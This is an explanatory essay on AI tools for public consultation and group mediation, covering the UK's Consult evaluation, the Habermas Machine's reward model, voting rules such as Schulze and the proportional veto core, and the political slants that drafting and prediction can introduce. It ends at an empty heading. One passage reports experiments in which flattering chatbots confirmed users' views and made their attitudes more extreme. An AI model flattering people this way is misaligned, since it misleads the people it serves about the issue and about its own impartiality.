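The British government has checked its own tool, Consult, against human analysts, using a Scottish consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reports that 2,075 individuals and 132 organizations responded. Consult proposed themes for six open-ended questions, Scottish officials refined them, and the tool then sorted the responses into the themes. Officials also sorted the responses by hand for comparison.

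*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the tool was generally good at this sorting. A UK Government press release gives its F1 score as 0.76. F1 combines the share of the tool's labels that the officials agreed with and the share of the officials' labels that the tool found. If the officials and the tool each assigned 100 labels, a score of 0.76 would mean that 76 matched. The tool would have missed 24 of the officials' labels and added 24 that they had not chosen.

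The BBC's *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers* reports that officials described the tool's results as "nearly identical" to those of human analysts. That description fits the ranking of themes better than the labels on individual responses. UKAuthority's *iAI claims early success for Consult AI tool* reports that the Incubator for AI, the government team behind the tool, said disagreements over labels had a negligible effect on the overall ranking of themes. The most common themes can easily keep their ranks even if a tool misses many of the responses that raise a rare one.

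Neither result can rule out a political slant. The F1 score would be the same whether the 24 missed labels were spread evenly across respondents, which would do little harm, or all came from people who opposed regulation. To check for a slant, the evaluators would need to calculate the error rate separately for supporters and opponents of each proposal. They could do the same for individuals and organizations, since organizations made up only 6 percent of respondents and may have written in a style that a model can sort more easily.

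*DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that language models wrote on proposed American regulations with comments from the public. About 60 percent of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16 percent of the public's, and only 0.8 percent were about personal experience, compared with 5.8 percent. The models' comments agreed most with those from government bodies and industry, which tend to write in the same procedural style. The study did not test summaries, but a summarizer with the same tendencies might give a trade association's submission more weight than a patient's account of a botched treatment.

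Consult offers some protection because it sorts responses into themes, which produces counts and keeps a link to the original comments. Officials can see on the dashboard if a response is in the wrong theme, but to find one that was left out of a theme, they would have to search the responses outside it.

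## How predicted approval and voting rules choose the winning statement

A consultation tool usually produces one summary, but a mediator like the Habermas Machine generates many drafts and selects one. The selection depends on the reward model's predictions and the aggregation rule that combines them, and it can favour one side even when the drafts taken together do not.

On older platforms such as Pol.is, participants cast the votes themselves. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that newer systems use language models first to write the statements and then to infer the votes that decide between them. A participant whose opinion the models misread could therefore lose influence at both steps.

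### Learning to predict a ballot

To train the Habermas Machine's reward model, the developers had participants rank four statements on the same question. Each ranking contains six comparisons between two statements. The reward model takes the question, one person's written opinion and one statement, and gives the statement a score. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns two scores into a prediction:

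probability that the person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the formula gives a 69 percent chance that the person prefers A. Training widens the gap between the scores if the person ranked A higher, and narrows or reverses it if they preferred B. After thousands of comparisons, the model can estimate which statements will appeal to someone who wrote a particular kind of opinion.

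Bakker and colleagues trained the reward model for their 2022 system in much the same way, except that they started from ratings on a seven-point scale. They ignored pairs of statements that a person had rated within one point of each other, which left 10,434 pairs. They also dropped about a third of the participants because their ratings changed too much when the same statement appeared twice. This removes inattentive participants, but it may also remove undecided ones, which would leave the model with less data on how undecided people choose.

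Training uses only the difference between two scores for the same member, so adding ten points to all of one member's scores would not change any prediction. A score of 2 may therefore mean different levels of approval for different members, and a rule that compares scores across members may be comparing numbers on different scales.

### How the Schulze method finds a winner

The Habermas Machine avoids this problem by using the scores only to rank the drafts for each member. The Schulze method then compares the drafts in pairs, and a draft that beats every other draft wins.

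Sometimes no draft beats every other draft head to head. Suppose nine people rank drafts A, B and C, and A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest win. The chain from A to C runs through B, and its narrowest win has six votes. The chain from C to A is a single win with five votes. A therefore finishes ahead of C. It also finishes ahead of B, so it wins.

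Chooi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong rule for finding common ground because it is majoritarian, so a slim majority can get its favourite however much everyone else dislikes it. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If slightly more than half the voters prefer the insult, it wins, because the method's protection against vote-splitting makes the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one would. They add that this protection covers only statements that every voter treats alike, so drafts that are merely similar can still affect the outcome unpredictably.

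### One group and three statements

An invented example shows how much the winning statement can depend on the rule. Five people discuss whether to close a high street to cars. Statement S1 would keep it open, S2 would close it on Sundays, and S3 would close it permanently. Three people prefer to keep it open and two want it closed. All five rate each statement from 1 to 7, and a rating of 5 or more counts as approval.

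| Statement | Rating from each of the three | Rating from each of the two | Average | Lowest rating | Approval among the three | Approval among the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: keep open | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| S2: close on Sundays | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| S3: close permanently | 1 | 7 | 3.4 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

The Schulze method picks S1, which beats each of the other statements by 3 votes to 2. The two opponents gave S1 the lowest possible rating, but this does not affect the result because a ranking does not record how strongly people feel.

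The 2022 system did use the strength of predicted approval, and Bakker and colleagues could move between its average and worst-off versions by changing one parameter. A standard formula for such a family of rules is

group score = (average of each member's score^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

When α is zero, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α rises, low scores count for more, and when α is very large, the result is close to the lowest score in the group. Near α = 1, the formula ranks drafts by the product of the members' scores, which was another option in the 2022 system. S2 wins under all of these settings. Its product is 3,125, compared with 343 for S1 and 49 for S3.

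Averaging protects smaller minorities less well. If four members wanted to keep the street open and only one wanted it closed, S1 would average 5.8 and beat S2. Choosing by the worst-off member's approval would still select S2, but then anyone who disliked every statement except their own favourite could decide the result.

### Equal approval from each side

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard called "maximum equal approval". An AI's answer on a controversial topic should win approval from the same percentage of people on each side, and that percentage should be as high as possible. S2 meets this standard in the example because everyone on both sides approves of it.

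Stray means something different by approval than the Habermas Machine's developers do. The developers ask members whether they personally agree with the statement. Stray would ask whether the answer fairly includes their perspective, given that it may include others too. Someone who wants the high street closed could approve, in Stray's sense, of a text that reports both positions and recommends neither. Stray's measure therefore suits summaries, but it is less useful when a group needs to choose a policy, because a text can represent everyone fairly without recommending one.

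The definition is also ambiguous. Suppose 80 percent of one side and 70 percent of the other approve of one text, while 60 percent of each approve of another. Strict equality favours the second text, although fewer people on both sides approve of it. But Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which favours the first text because at least 70 percent of each side approve of it. The second reading seems preferable, since there is little point in making both sides less satisfied just to make their approval equal.

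Someone has to define the sides in advance. This is easy for a yes-or-no question about a high street but harder for a discussion of immigration, which may divide people differently over asylum, work visas and housing. Each side also counts equally, so a side with 5 percent of the members would have as much influence as one with 95 percent.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues tested a definition of political neutrality based on approval across opposing viewpoints, using 208,152 evaluations of AI responses by 7,434 people. The responses answered questions about controversial issues and were not statements written for a group. Still, the study suggests that collecting such judgments from real people is feasible, at least for evaluating a system before a public body adopts it.

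### A veto in proportion to a group's size

Chooi and colleagues prefer the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in the early 1980s. It gives every possible coalition of members some power to block a statement, so nobody needs to define the sides beforehand. Larger coalitions can block more easily. A coalition blocks a statement if

share of the members in the coalition + share of the possible statements that they all prefer > 100%

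The veto core contains every statement that no coalition can block. Because a language model can write an almost unlimited number of statements, Chooi and colleagues measure the share of statements by how often the model would produce each kind. They also allow a small tolerance, epsilon, so a coalition can block a statement only if its two shares add up to more than 100 percent plus epsilon.

Suppose the drafting model is equally likely to write S1, S2 or S3, and the tolerance is zero. The two members who want the street closed make up 40 percent of the group. They prefer S2 and S3, which together make up 67 percent of the drafts, to S1. The total is 107 percent, so they can block S1. The three who want it open make up 60 percent of the group and prefer S1 and S2, also 67 percent of the drafts, to S3. Their total is 127 percent, so they can block S3.

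Neither coalition can block S2. The three-person coalition prefers only S1 to S2, for a total of 93 percent (60 plus 33), and the two-person coalition prefers only S3 to S2, for a total of 73 percent (40 plus 33). S2 is therefore the only statement in the veto core.

Moulin also devised a simple procedure for finding such a statement. Members take turns deleting the remaining draft they like least. If there are six drafts, two of each kind, the three members who want the street open delete both S3 drafts and one S2 draft, and the other two members delete both S1 drafts. One S2 draft remains, whatever order the members go in.

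### What happens when the drafts are slanted

Now suppose the members and their ratings stay the same, but the drafting model is biased towards keeping streets open to cars. It writes something like S1 80 percent of the time, and something like S2 or S3 10 percent of the time each.

The two members who want the street closed still dislike S1, but the statements they prefer now make up only 20 percent of the drafts. Added to their 40 percent of the group, this makes 60 percent, so they can no longer block S1. The other three members prefer S1 to the compromise, S2, and their 60 percent of the group plus 80 percent of the drafts is more than enough to block S2. S1 is now the only statement in the veto core.

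The deletion procedure shows why. With four drafts like S1 and one each like S2 and S3, the two opponents can delete only two of the S1 drafts. The majority deletes S3, then S2, and has to use its last deletion on one of its own favourites, which still leaves one S1 draft.

The table shows how the result depends on what the model tends to write.

| How the model drafts | S1 | S2 | S3 | Statement in the veto core |
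|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 33% | 33% | 33% | S2 |
| Mostly for keeping the street open | 80% | 10% | 10% | S1 |
| Mostly for closing it | 15% | 15% | 70% | S3 |
| In proportion to members' first choices | 60% | 0% | 40% | S1 |
| In proportion to members' ratings | 35% | 38% | 26% | S2 |

When 70 percent of the drafts favour closing the street, two members can impose S3 on the other three. With a sufficiently slanted model, a rule designed to protect minorities can therefore favour either the majority or the minority. In a group divided evenly between two statements, even a slight slant would decide the outcome, because only the statement that the model writes more often would be in the core.

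The other rules are less sensitive to how often each kind of draft appears. Average approval, worst-off approval and equal approval would still choose S2 if even one draft resembled it. But even a fair rule cannot choose a compromise that a slanted model leaves out of its drafts. If each draft has an independent 10 percent chance of resembling S2, a batch of sixteen will contain no such draft about 19 percent of the time. If the chance is 2 percent, the compromise will be missing from 72 percent of batches.

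Writing more drafts makes it less likely that a rare compromise will be missing, but it does not correct the slant in the veto core. Chooi and colleagues show that a batch of ln(1/δ)/ε drafts will contain a statement in the core, within tolerance ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For sixteen drafts and 95 percent confidence, the tolerance is about 0.19, or nearly one member's share of a group of five. About sixty drafts would reduce it to 0.05. The guarantee is relative to what the drafting model tends to write, so a larger sample from a slanted model reflects its slant more accurately.

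Chooi and colleagues say that the distribution of drafts has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a base model, or choosing a voter at random and having a model write a statement from that person's perspective. The second method is attractive because the drafts would reflect the group and not the model's habits. In the high street example, though, it would produce no compromise if each draft simply stated one member's favourite option, and the core would contain only S1. They also propose giving more weight to statements that voters value more highly, which would favour S2. But a mediator would need the members' ratings to set the weights, and it would usually have only predictions.

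### How much the rule matters in practice

The rules disagree sharply in an example designed to separate them, but they may often agree in real groups. Bakker and colleagues compared choosing drafts by average approval, by the product of approvals and by the worst-off member's approval, and had participants rate the results. No rule did best by the standard it was meant to maximize. The only clear difference was that drafts chosen by average approval scored higher with the least satisfied member than drafts chosen to please that member.

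They suggest that choosing by average approval already tends to help the least satisfied members, so the rules would differ little in what they choose. Another possible explanation is that finding the worst-off member requires comparing one person's score with another's, and the reward model's training never made those scores comparable. The sixteen drafts may also have been so similar that the choice of rule made little difference.

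Selection still made a difference. On questions that divided the group, everyone at least somewhat agreed with 41 percent of the statements when drafts were selected by predicted average approval, compared with 32 percent when the same fine-tuned model was used without selection. Predicting approval therefore seems to have mattered more than the formula for combining the predictions.

Chooi and colleagues compared a wider range of rules in a simulation. GPT-5 Mini played 100 voters with detailed personal profiles and wrote 100 statements on each of six topics. Each rule could use only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers measured how much tolerance was needed for the chosen statement to fall in the veto core for all 100 voters, with zero as the best score.

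On abortion, the Schulze method needed an average tolerance of 0.011, compared with 0.001 for a method designed to find the core. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, needed 0.087 and did worse than choosing a statement at random. The Schulze method's failures were therefore small in these tests, although the rule does not prevent larger ones.

Results were much worse when a GPT model wrote a new compromise for an electorate made up only of conservatives. The table shows the average tolerance needed on abortion for this electorate and for a mixed one.

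| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Method designed to find the veto core | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| GPT, given 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| GPT, also given the voters' rankings | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| GPT, given the topic and voters' profiles | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Statement chosen at random | 0.061 | 0.175 |

A tolerance of 0.231 means that some coalition could block the model's compromise with 23 percentage points to spare. The model did worse than a random choice even though it had 20 statements written from conservative perspectives. Its results on healthcare and policing also worsened, but by much less. Chooi and colleagues expected language models to struggle with any one-sided electorate, because developers train them to suit the general public. The conservative result alone therefore does not establish a left-wing lean. The voters were also simulated, and real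 conservatives might have ranked the statements differently. Even so, the comparison favours letting people or a voting rule choose among varied drafts over having a model write the compromise.

### How much weight minority opinions received

The Habermas Machine uses a majoritarian rule, so its statements might mainly reflect the majority's views. To test this, Tessler and colleagues used an embedding model to place each opinion and group statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement. They then estimated the weight of the majority and minority positions in each statement.

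If the majority's opinions averaged 1 on this line and the minority's averaged 0, a statement at 0.71 would give the minority a weight of 0.29. That was the average weight in the first round of statements, and it matched the minority's average share of the group, 29 percent. After members wrote critiques, the minority's weight in the revised statements rose to 0.36.

This is good evidence that the machine did not routinely ignore minorities. The Schulze method gives no special protection to a minority, so the proportional result probably came from drafts that already combined the two sides' positions. A different drafting model could produce a different balance under the same rule. The higher weight after critiques suggests that letting people object to a draft can help correct it.

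Chooi and colleagues object that the finding "only holds on average". If minorities had a weight of 0.58 in half the groups and zero in the other half, the average would still be 0.29, even though half the minorities had no influence. Tessler and colleagues found that 96 percent of group statements fell between the most opposed opinions in their group, but a statement within that range can still be very close to the majority's end. A guarantee like the veto core would apply to each group separately, although only relative to the available drafts.

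The measure is also a limited test of representation, because a text's position on the line reflects which side it favours and how strongly, but not whether it includes the minority's reasons. The line is a fairly rough guide even to people's positions, since the placement of their written opinions accounted for 41 percent of the variation in their ratings. Outside raters thought the machine's statements captured the majority's perspective better than those of human mediators, but found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

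### When the model predicts some people better than others

A simulated election gives every member one ballot, but a reward model fills it in by predicting the member's preferences. Those predictions may be more accurate for some members than for others.

Suppose a model predicts which of two drafts each member of a five-person group will choose. It is right 80 percent of the time for liberals and 60 percent of the time for conservatives, and its errors are independent. In each group, all the liberals prefer one draft and all the conservatives prefer the other. With perfect predictions, the side with three members would always win.

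| Majority in the group | How often the majority's draft wins with unequal accuracy | How often it wins if accuracy is 70% for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Three liberals, two conservatives | 77% | 58% |
| Three conservatives, two liberals | 38% | 58% |

Each mistake the model makes about a conservative's preference adds a vote for the liberals' draft, and it makes more mistakes about conservatives than about liberals. Over many groups, the selected statements would lean toward the liberals, because the model predicts their preferences better. This would happen even if its drafts are balanced and though nobody has told it to favour liberals.

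Averaging predicted scores could make this worse. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model that assigns 80 percent probability to a member's choice scores the two drafts about 1.39 points apart, while a model that assigns 60 percent scores them only 0.41 apart. One member whose choice is predicted at 80 percent could then outweigh three whose choices are predicted at 60 percent. Ranked ballots avoid this unequal weighting, but they do not correct the wrong predictions.

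The evidence that models predict some groups better than others comes from *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024). On a website, 267 Brazilians made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on half the participants and had the models predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education, location and political views. The most accurate model, Llama 2, was right 77 percent of the time.

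All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people better than others. Only three predicted younger people better, and the difference was slight. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes all three patterns as consistent biases, which overstates the finding about age. The models showed no consistent difference between men and women.

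Liberals outnumbered conservatives in the data, which could have given the models more practice at predicting them. To correct for this, Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on equal numbers from the groups they were comparing, but the gaps remained. The models might know more about liberals from their original training text, or liberals' choices might have been more uniform and easier to predict. In a mediator, either cause would affect the ballots the same way.

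It is uncertain how far these results apply to the Habermas Machine. Gudiño and colleagues' models made predictions from a short demographic profile, while the Habermas Machine's reward model uses a paragraph in which the member explains their view. That should help it predict the views of conservatives who don't fit a stereotype. It could also introduce a new inequality, because people who write clearly may be easier to predict. Sharoff notes that the Habermas Machine study did not account for differences between subpopulations.

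Replacing the reward model with a more powerful chatbot might not solve the problem. Tessler and colleagues compared their specially trained models with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that was given only instructions. Gemini did worse, including at predicting how people would rank statements. Gemini 1.5 is several generations old, and current models may well do better. But a model that is accurate overall could still be less accurate for one side, so anyone building a mediator from a newer model would still need to measure its accuracy separately for each side.

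The real vote that follows the simulated ones gives members some protection. A conservative majority could still choose its preferred statement if that statement had won any of the simulated elections (usually four). However, the same reward model predicted the ballots in all of them. If its predictions were wrong for one member, they would probably be wrong in a similar way each time, and a draft that the member would have ranked first might never reach the real vote.

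## What kinds of statement win when approval is the goal

A mediator with no political lean could still have political effects if some kinds of text win approval more easily than others. Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the Habermas Machine to produce statements that groups endorsed highly. Any feature that helps a draft win that election will therefore tend to recur in group statements.

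Five features seem likely to help a statement win approval: vague wording, general principles instead of specific measures, phrasing that gives something to both sides, new third options, and caution about change. The case for them rests mostly on theory, related experiments and a few examples. The machine's developers did measure the effect of a sixth feature, length.

### Vague wording

In an invented example, five people agree that their city should charge cars to enter the centre, but each wants a different daily charge, either £2, £4, £6, £8 or £10. Each person rates a statement 7 out of 7 if it matches their own figure, and half a point lower for every pound of difference.

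| Statement | Wants £2 | Wants £4 | Wants £6 | Wants £8 | Wants £10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city should charge £6" | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| "The city should charge a fair amount", if each assumes their own figure | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| The same words, if each assumes the figure furthest from their own | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |

The vague statement wins if members read it hopefully rather than fearing the worst. Political scientists have studied the same problem in elections. In *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972), Kenneth Shepsle treated a candidate with an unclear position like a lottery ticket. Voters who dislike risk prefer a clear candidate, but an ambiguous one can beat a candidate at the political centre if enough voters are willing to gamble. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling tested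 the idea on a representative sample of American voters. Ambiguity did not put voters off and sometimes attracted them. They read vague candidates from their own party optimistically, but did not read the other party's pessimistically.

A group statement has no party label, so part of this effect may not carry over. But members know that the mediator has read their opinions, which could encourage them to assume that "a fair amount" means the amount they favor.

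In one experiment, people discovered the tactic for themselves. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 American university students to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. GPT-4.1 predicted how strongly each of 90 previously interviewed people would support a policy. Students could revise their text as often as they liked, and those whose policies won the most support received a $50 bonus. Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while a control group saw only the spread of predicted support.

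One student in the control group described adding more and more words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself". Another, who could hear the reasons, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Average predicted support rose from about 50 percent to between 70 and 75 percent in both groups. The researchers also scored how specific the policies were from 0 to 3, where 1 means a general direction and 2 means one definite detail, such as a figure. The control group averaged 1.57 and the students who could hear the reasons averaged 1.68, which is not a significant difference. These averages cannot show whether the vaguer versions won more support. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people who pursue predicted approval will try vagueness, but not that vagueness raises approval. The support was also only predicted by GPT-4.1, which matched the interviewees' own votes 82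 percent of the time when the researchers checked.

The Habermas Machine has some protection against empty statements because its developers trained the drafting model on statements that participants had rated as high in quality, and trained the reward model on quality ratings as well as rankings. Tessler and colleagues reported in 2024 that outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of human mediators. The human mediators were also seeking approval, since they earned a bonus for each statement that their group preferred. The comparison suggests that the machine was no blander than people with the same goal, but it doesn't show how specific either would have been with a different goal.

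Those results come from groups of about five. The 2026 paper warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". As a possible remedy, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Letting residents inspect the statements at every level would make the process easier to check. But a specific proposal would have to survive three rounds. If it had a 70 percent chance in each, it would reach the final statement only about a third of the time.

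Politically, a vague statement leaves the decision to someone else. If a council adopts the statement about a fair charge, its officials will choose the figure, and they can say that residents agreed to it.

### Principles without measures

A statement can be clear about a principle without proposing any specific measure. Each measure it includes gives members another reason to object. Suppose 80 percent of people would accept any given measure, members reject a statement that contains any measure they can't accept, and their reactions are independent. A statement with one measure will then satisfy all five members of a group 33 percent of the time, and a statement with three measures only 4 percent of the time. A principle that 95 percent of people accept will satisfy all five 77 percent of the time.

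This problem is older than AI mediators. In the Delphi method, experts answer several rounds of questionnaires and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) argues that seeking consensus can push such panels toward general statements that omit the conditions and exceptions experts care about.

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, similarly warn that relying on agreement, as they did in their 2024 work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, may favour bland, abstract statements. Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's. Software then picked out the most widely supported ones, partly by looking at each statement's level of agreement in the group that liked it least. Under this kind of scoring, a detail that only one group dislikes can be enough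 to eliminate a statement. Language models turned the selected statements into polished collective ones, which human experts reviewed before a final vote. The process could still produce substantive results. The final statements included joint demands to world leaders, and at least 84 percent of the participants on each side agreed with every statement.

How an organizer words the question may matter as much as how the mediator selects the answer. Students in the *Agora* experiment had to say what the minimum wage should be, but on hiring they only had to say whether companies should favour domestic applicants. With specificity rescaled to 0–100, the control group scored 62 on the minimum wage and 42 on hiring, and the other students scored 68 and 44. The students also knew more about the minimum wage than about hiring, which may explain some of the gap, but an organizer who wants a specific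 figure should probably ask for one.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case, and he defends such agreements. One resident might want to protect a marsh because it is God's creation and another because it prevents floods. Both can vote to protect it without settling their differences or giving up a deeply held belief.

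This is a good defence of a group statement that proposes a definite measure and leaves the reasons open, but a weaker defence of one that gives reasons and leaves the measure open. Sunstein sees some value in agreeing on an abstraction first, as when a constitution protects free speech without saying what counts as speech. But courts then work out the details in public and give reasons, whereas officials may work out the details after a consultation with much less scrutiny. The government of the day would benefit most from a statement that asylum decisions should be "fair and efficient", because it could use the statement to justify either faster approvals or faster refusals.

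Developers can instruct a model to be more definite. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) uses a prompt that requires a "single, clear stance" with a very high level of detail and rules out listing several viewpoints. The system writes a separate statement for each of several groups of users, so the statements can disagree. A mediator that has to write one statement for everyone would be more likely to leave somebody out if it followed the same instruction.

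### Something for every side

Models trained on human approval tend to flatter people by confirming what they already believe. In experiments by Enríquez and colleagues, flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants thought the chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and the one that disagreed was biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions.

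In a divided group, a mediator can praise each side's concerns in turn, even though it cannot agree with everyone. Each member may then mainly notice the sentence that supports their own view. If so, members' belief that a statement is impartial would be weak evidence that it is. This prediction extrapolates from experiments with single users, and researchers have yet to test it on group statements.

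The *Agora* results provide some evidence that acknowledging the other side may make a statement better without making it more popular, at least with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Policies from students who could hear the interviewees' reasons scored 0.59 out of 1 for acknowledging other perspectives, compared with 0.31 for the control group. This was the clearest difference between the two sets of policies, but it did not lead to noticeably higher predicted support.

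When both-sides phrasing does win, it has the same political effect as hedging. It can hide a clear majority for change, which suits members who are content with current policy.

### A proposal that nobody made

A mediator can introduce a new position instead of choosing between the members' positions. The group that discussed compulsory voting endorsed a statement that did this by proposing that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout. Its members chose among statements from four versions of the system, and the winner came from the full version, which includes a simulated election.

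A new option has an advantage over the old ones because nobody has argued against it yet. Members arrive with reasons for or against compulsory voting, but they may never have thought about what a turnout campaign costs or whether such campaigns work. A statement proposing a campaign also lets both people who want more voters and people who dislike fines feel they have gained something.

However, the proposal was closer to what opponents of compulsory voting wanted. It kept voting voluntary and offered supporters a different policy as compensation. One member still disagreed with the rest at the end.

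It is unclear whether the new idea helped the statement win, because the statement mainly opposed compulsory voting and might have won anyway. Researchers could test this by showing similar groups the statement with and without the idea. A new idea is also not necessarily a sign of steering. Tessler and colleagues point out that common ground often involves a synthesis that goes beyond the original opinions, and a mediator that could only repeat what members said would be much less useful.

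A model risks offering the same compromise to thousands of groups. The 2022 statement on speed limits also proposed a mild government programme, and neither statement gave the cost of its programme. Two examples are far too few to establish a pattern, but if further examples showed one, it would tend to disadvantage both people who want strict rules and people who want the government to do less.

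### Keeping things as they are

The present law can win even when most members want to change it. Suppose two members of a group want to keep the present law on cannabis, two want to legalize it and one wants tougher penalties. The member who wants tougher penalties would rather keep the present law than legalize, so the present law beats legalization by three votes to two. It beats tougher penalties by four to one. A rule that compares statements in pairs will therefore choose the one that supports the present law.

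That isn't a fault in the mediator, since the members who want change disagree about its direction. The mediator would be biased if cautious wording won more often than members' preferences could explain. Proposals for a pilot scheme, a review or more consultation could well win this way, because people on every side can accept them without giving anything up. The delay would hurt anyone who needs the law to change soon.

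The evidence that seeking approval favors cautious statements is suggestive at best. Some models mostly voted No on Swiss referendums, but they were choosing for themselves, not for a group. Ravi and colleagues report that control-group students in the *Agora* experiment often sought compromise by lowering a figure or softening the language. For the minimum wage, a lower figure usually means a smaller change. The speed-limit and compulsory-voting statements both left the main policy as it was. But support for easier asylum rose during the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly, so mediation does not always make people more cautious.

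A preference for current policy can help the left or the right, depending on the law at the time, and an organizer may be able to influence what counts as current policy. For example, if a council asks residents whether to cancel a scheme it has already announced, the cautious answer may be to let it go ahead.

### Length

The Habermas Machine's statements averaged 126 words, about 20 percent more than the human mediators' 105, even though the researchers had tried several ways of getting the human mediators to write more. Length affected participants' rankings and their ratings of endorsement and quality, apparently in favour of longer statements. But when Tessler and colleagues controlled for length, participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly than the human mediators', and groups still preferred revised statements to initial ones.

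Length was therefore shown to affect the preference, but it does not fully explain it. Some of that effect may be deserved, because a longer statement has room for reasons from more members. Controlling for length does not rule out the influence of the other features, since a long statement can be as vague as a short one.

The developers have published their questions and data, so other researchers could have people who don't know the rankings label each statement for specificity, both-sides phrasing, new proposals and support for current policy. The researchers could then check whether those features predicted which statements members ranked first. This would be more informative than another comparison with human mediators.

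### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics think a mediator should not try to maximize agreement at all. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine makes agreement a necessary outcome, because its process cannot end with members recognizing that their positions are irreconcilable. The paper also argues that the developers misread Habermas, for whom people deliberating must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and whatever they decide must remain open to challenge.

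In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how morally inclusive it is. An article in Communications of the ACM accepts the experiments' statistical findings but argues that the developers have an overly simple view of deliberation.

The developers, Tessler and colleagues, had partly anticipated this criticism. They wrote that a group statement can reflect a wide range of opinions. Members may endorse it as a form of "settled disagreement" because they consider the process fair, even if they don't share every view in it. Palomo Hernández replies that the design still treats deliberation as complete once the final statement is produced.

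The developers' explanation is plausible, but their ratings of personal agreement cannot confirm it. A high rating could mean that a member supported the proposal or that they thought it described the group's disagreement fairly. Asking members about support and fairness separately would distinguish the two.

Palomo Hernández's objection is also too strong in one respect, because a draft can state that the group remains divided, and members can rank it first. But the machine always selects a winner, even if every draft is poor. An operator could let members end without a common statement, and could publish the endorsement ratings alongside any statement they adopt. Neither change would address the further complaint that members never argue with one another directly.

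Another possibility is to keep approval as one goal among several. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes choosing the draft with the highest value of

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects each cluster of opinions, diversity gives extra weight to minority clusters, and erasure penalizes leaving out important criticisms. The facilitators and participants' representatives would agree in advance on limits for the four weights. Suppose a vague draft scores 0.9 for endorsement and 0.4 for coverage, while a more detailed one scores 0.75 and 0.8. The vague draft wins if only endorsement counts, but the detailed one wins if endorsement and coverage count equally and the other two measures are ignored.

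Zaghouani's proposed design still needs testing, and it could replace one problem with another, because a draft that mentioned every opinion and decided nothing would score well on coverage. Zaghouani would also require each draft to have a line naming the unresolved conflicts, which would at least make it harder to present such a draft as agreement.

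## Which way opinions moved in the Habermas Machine experiments

In the experiments by Tessler and colleagues, members of a group tended to end up closer together in their own views on the issue, which endorsing a group statement doesn't require. They moved toward the side that had more support at the start more often than away from it. On some questions, many groups moved in the same direction.

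### Who took part and what they rated

The team ran the experiments in 2023. It trained the machine on data from 2,473 of the 5,734 participants and tested it on other people, most of whom came from an online recruitment platform. In a typical session, a group of about five discussed three questions in an hour. Before the first discussion and after the last, each person rated a position statement on every question, such as "Taxes are too high". The second rating came within an hour of the first, too soon to show whether a change lasted.

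The main results come from three cohorts totalling 1,692 people, whose 349 groups held 1,047 discussions. Other cohorts provided comparisons:

| Cohort | People | What members read | Group agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cohorts | 1,692 | The machine's statements, before and after critiques | Up 5.9 to 9.3 points |
| Opinion exposure | 372 | One another's opinions, with no group statement | No significant change |
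| Human mediator | 439 | One statement from the machine and one from a person | Up by a similar amount when the person's statement won |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | The machine's statements, before and after critiques | Significantly up |

In the main cohorts, groups preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 percent of the time, but possibly only because they had put more work into it. To test this, the team had a further 245 people write critiques, which the machine used for only some of the new statements. Groups ranked the statements that used critiques higher, so the critiques did improve the text.

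### How far the groups converged

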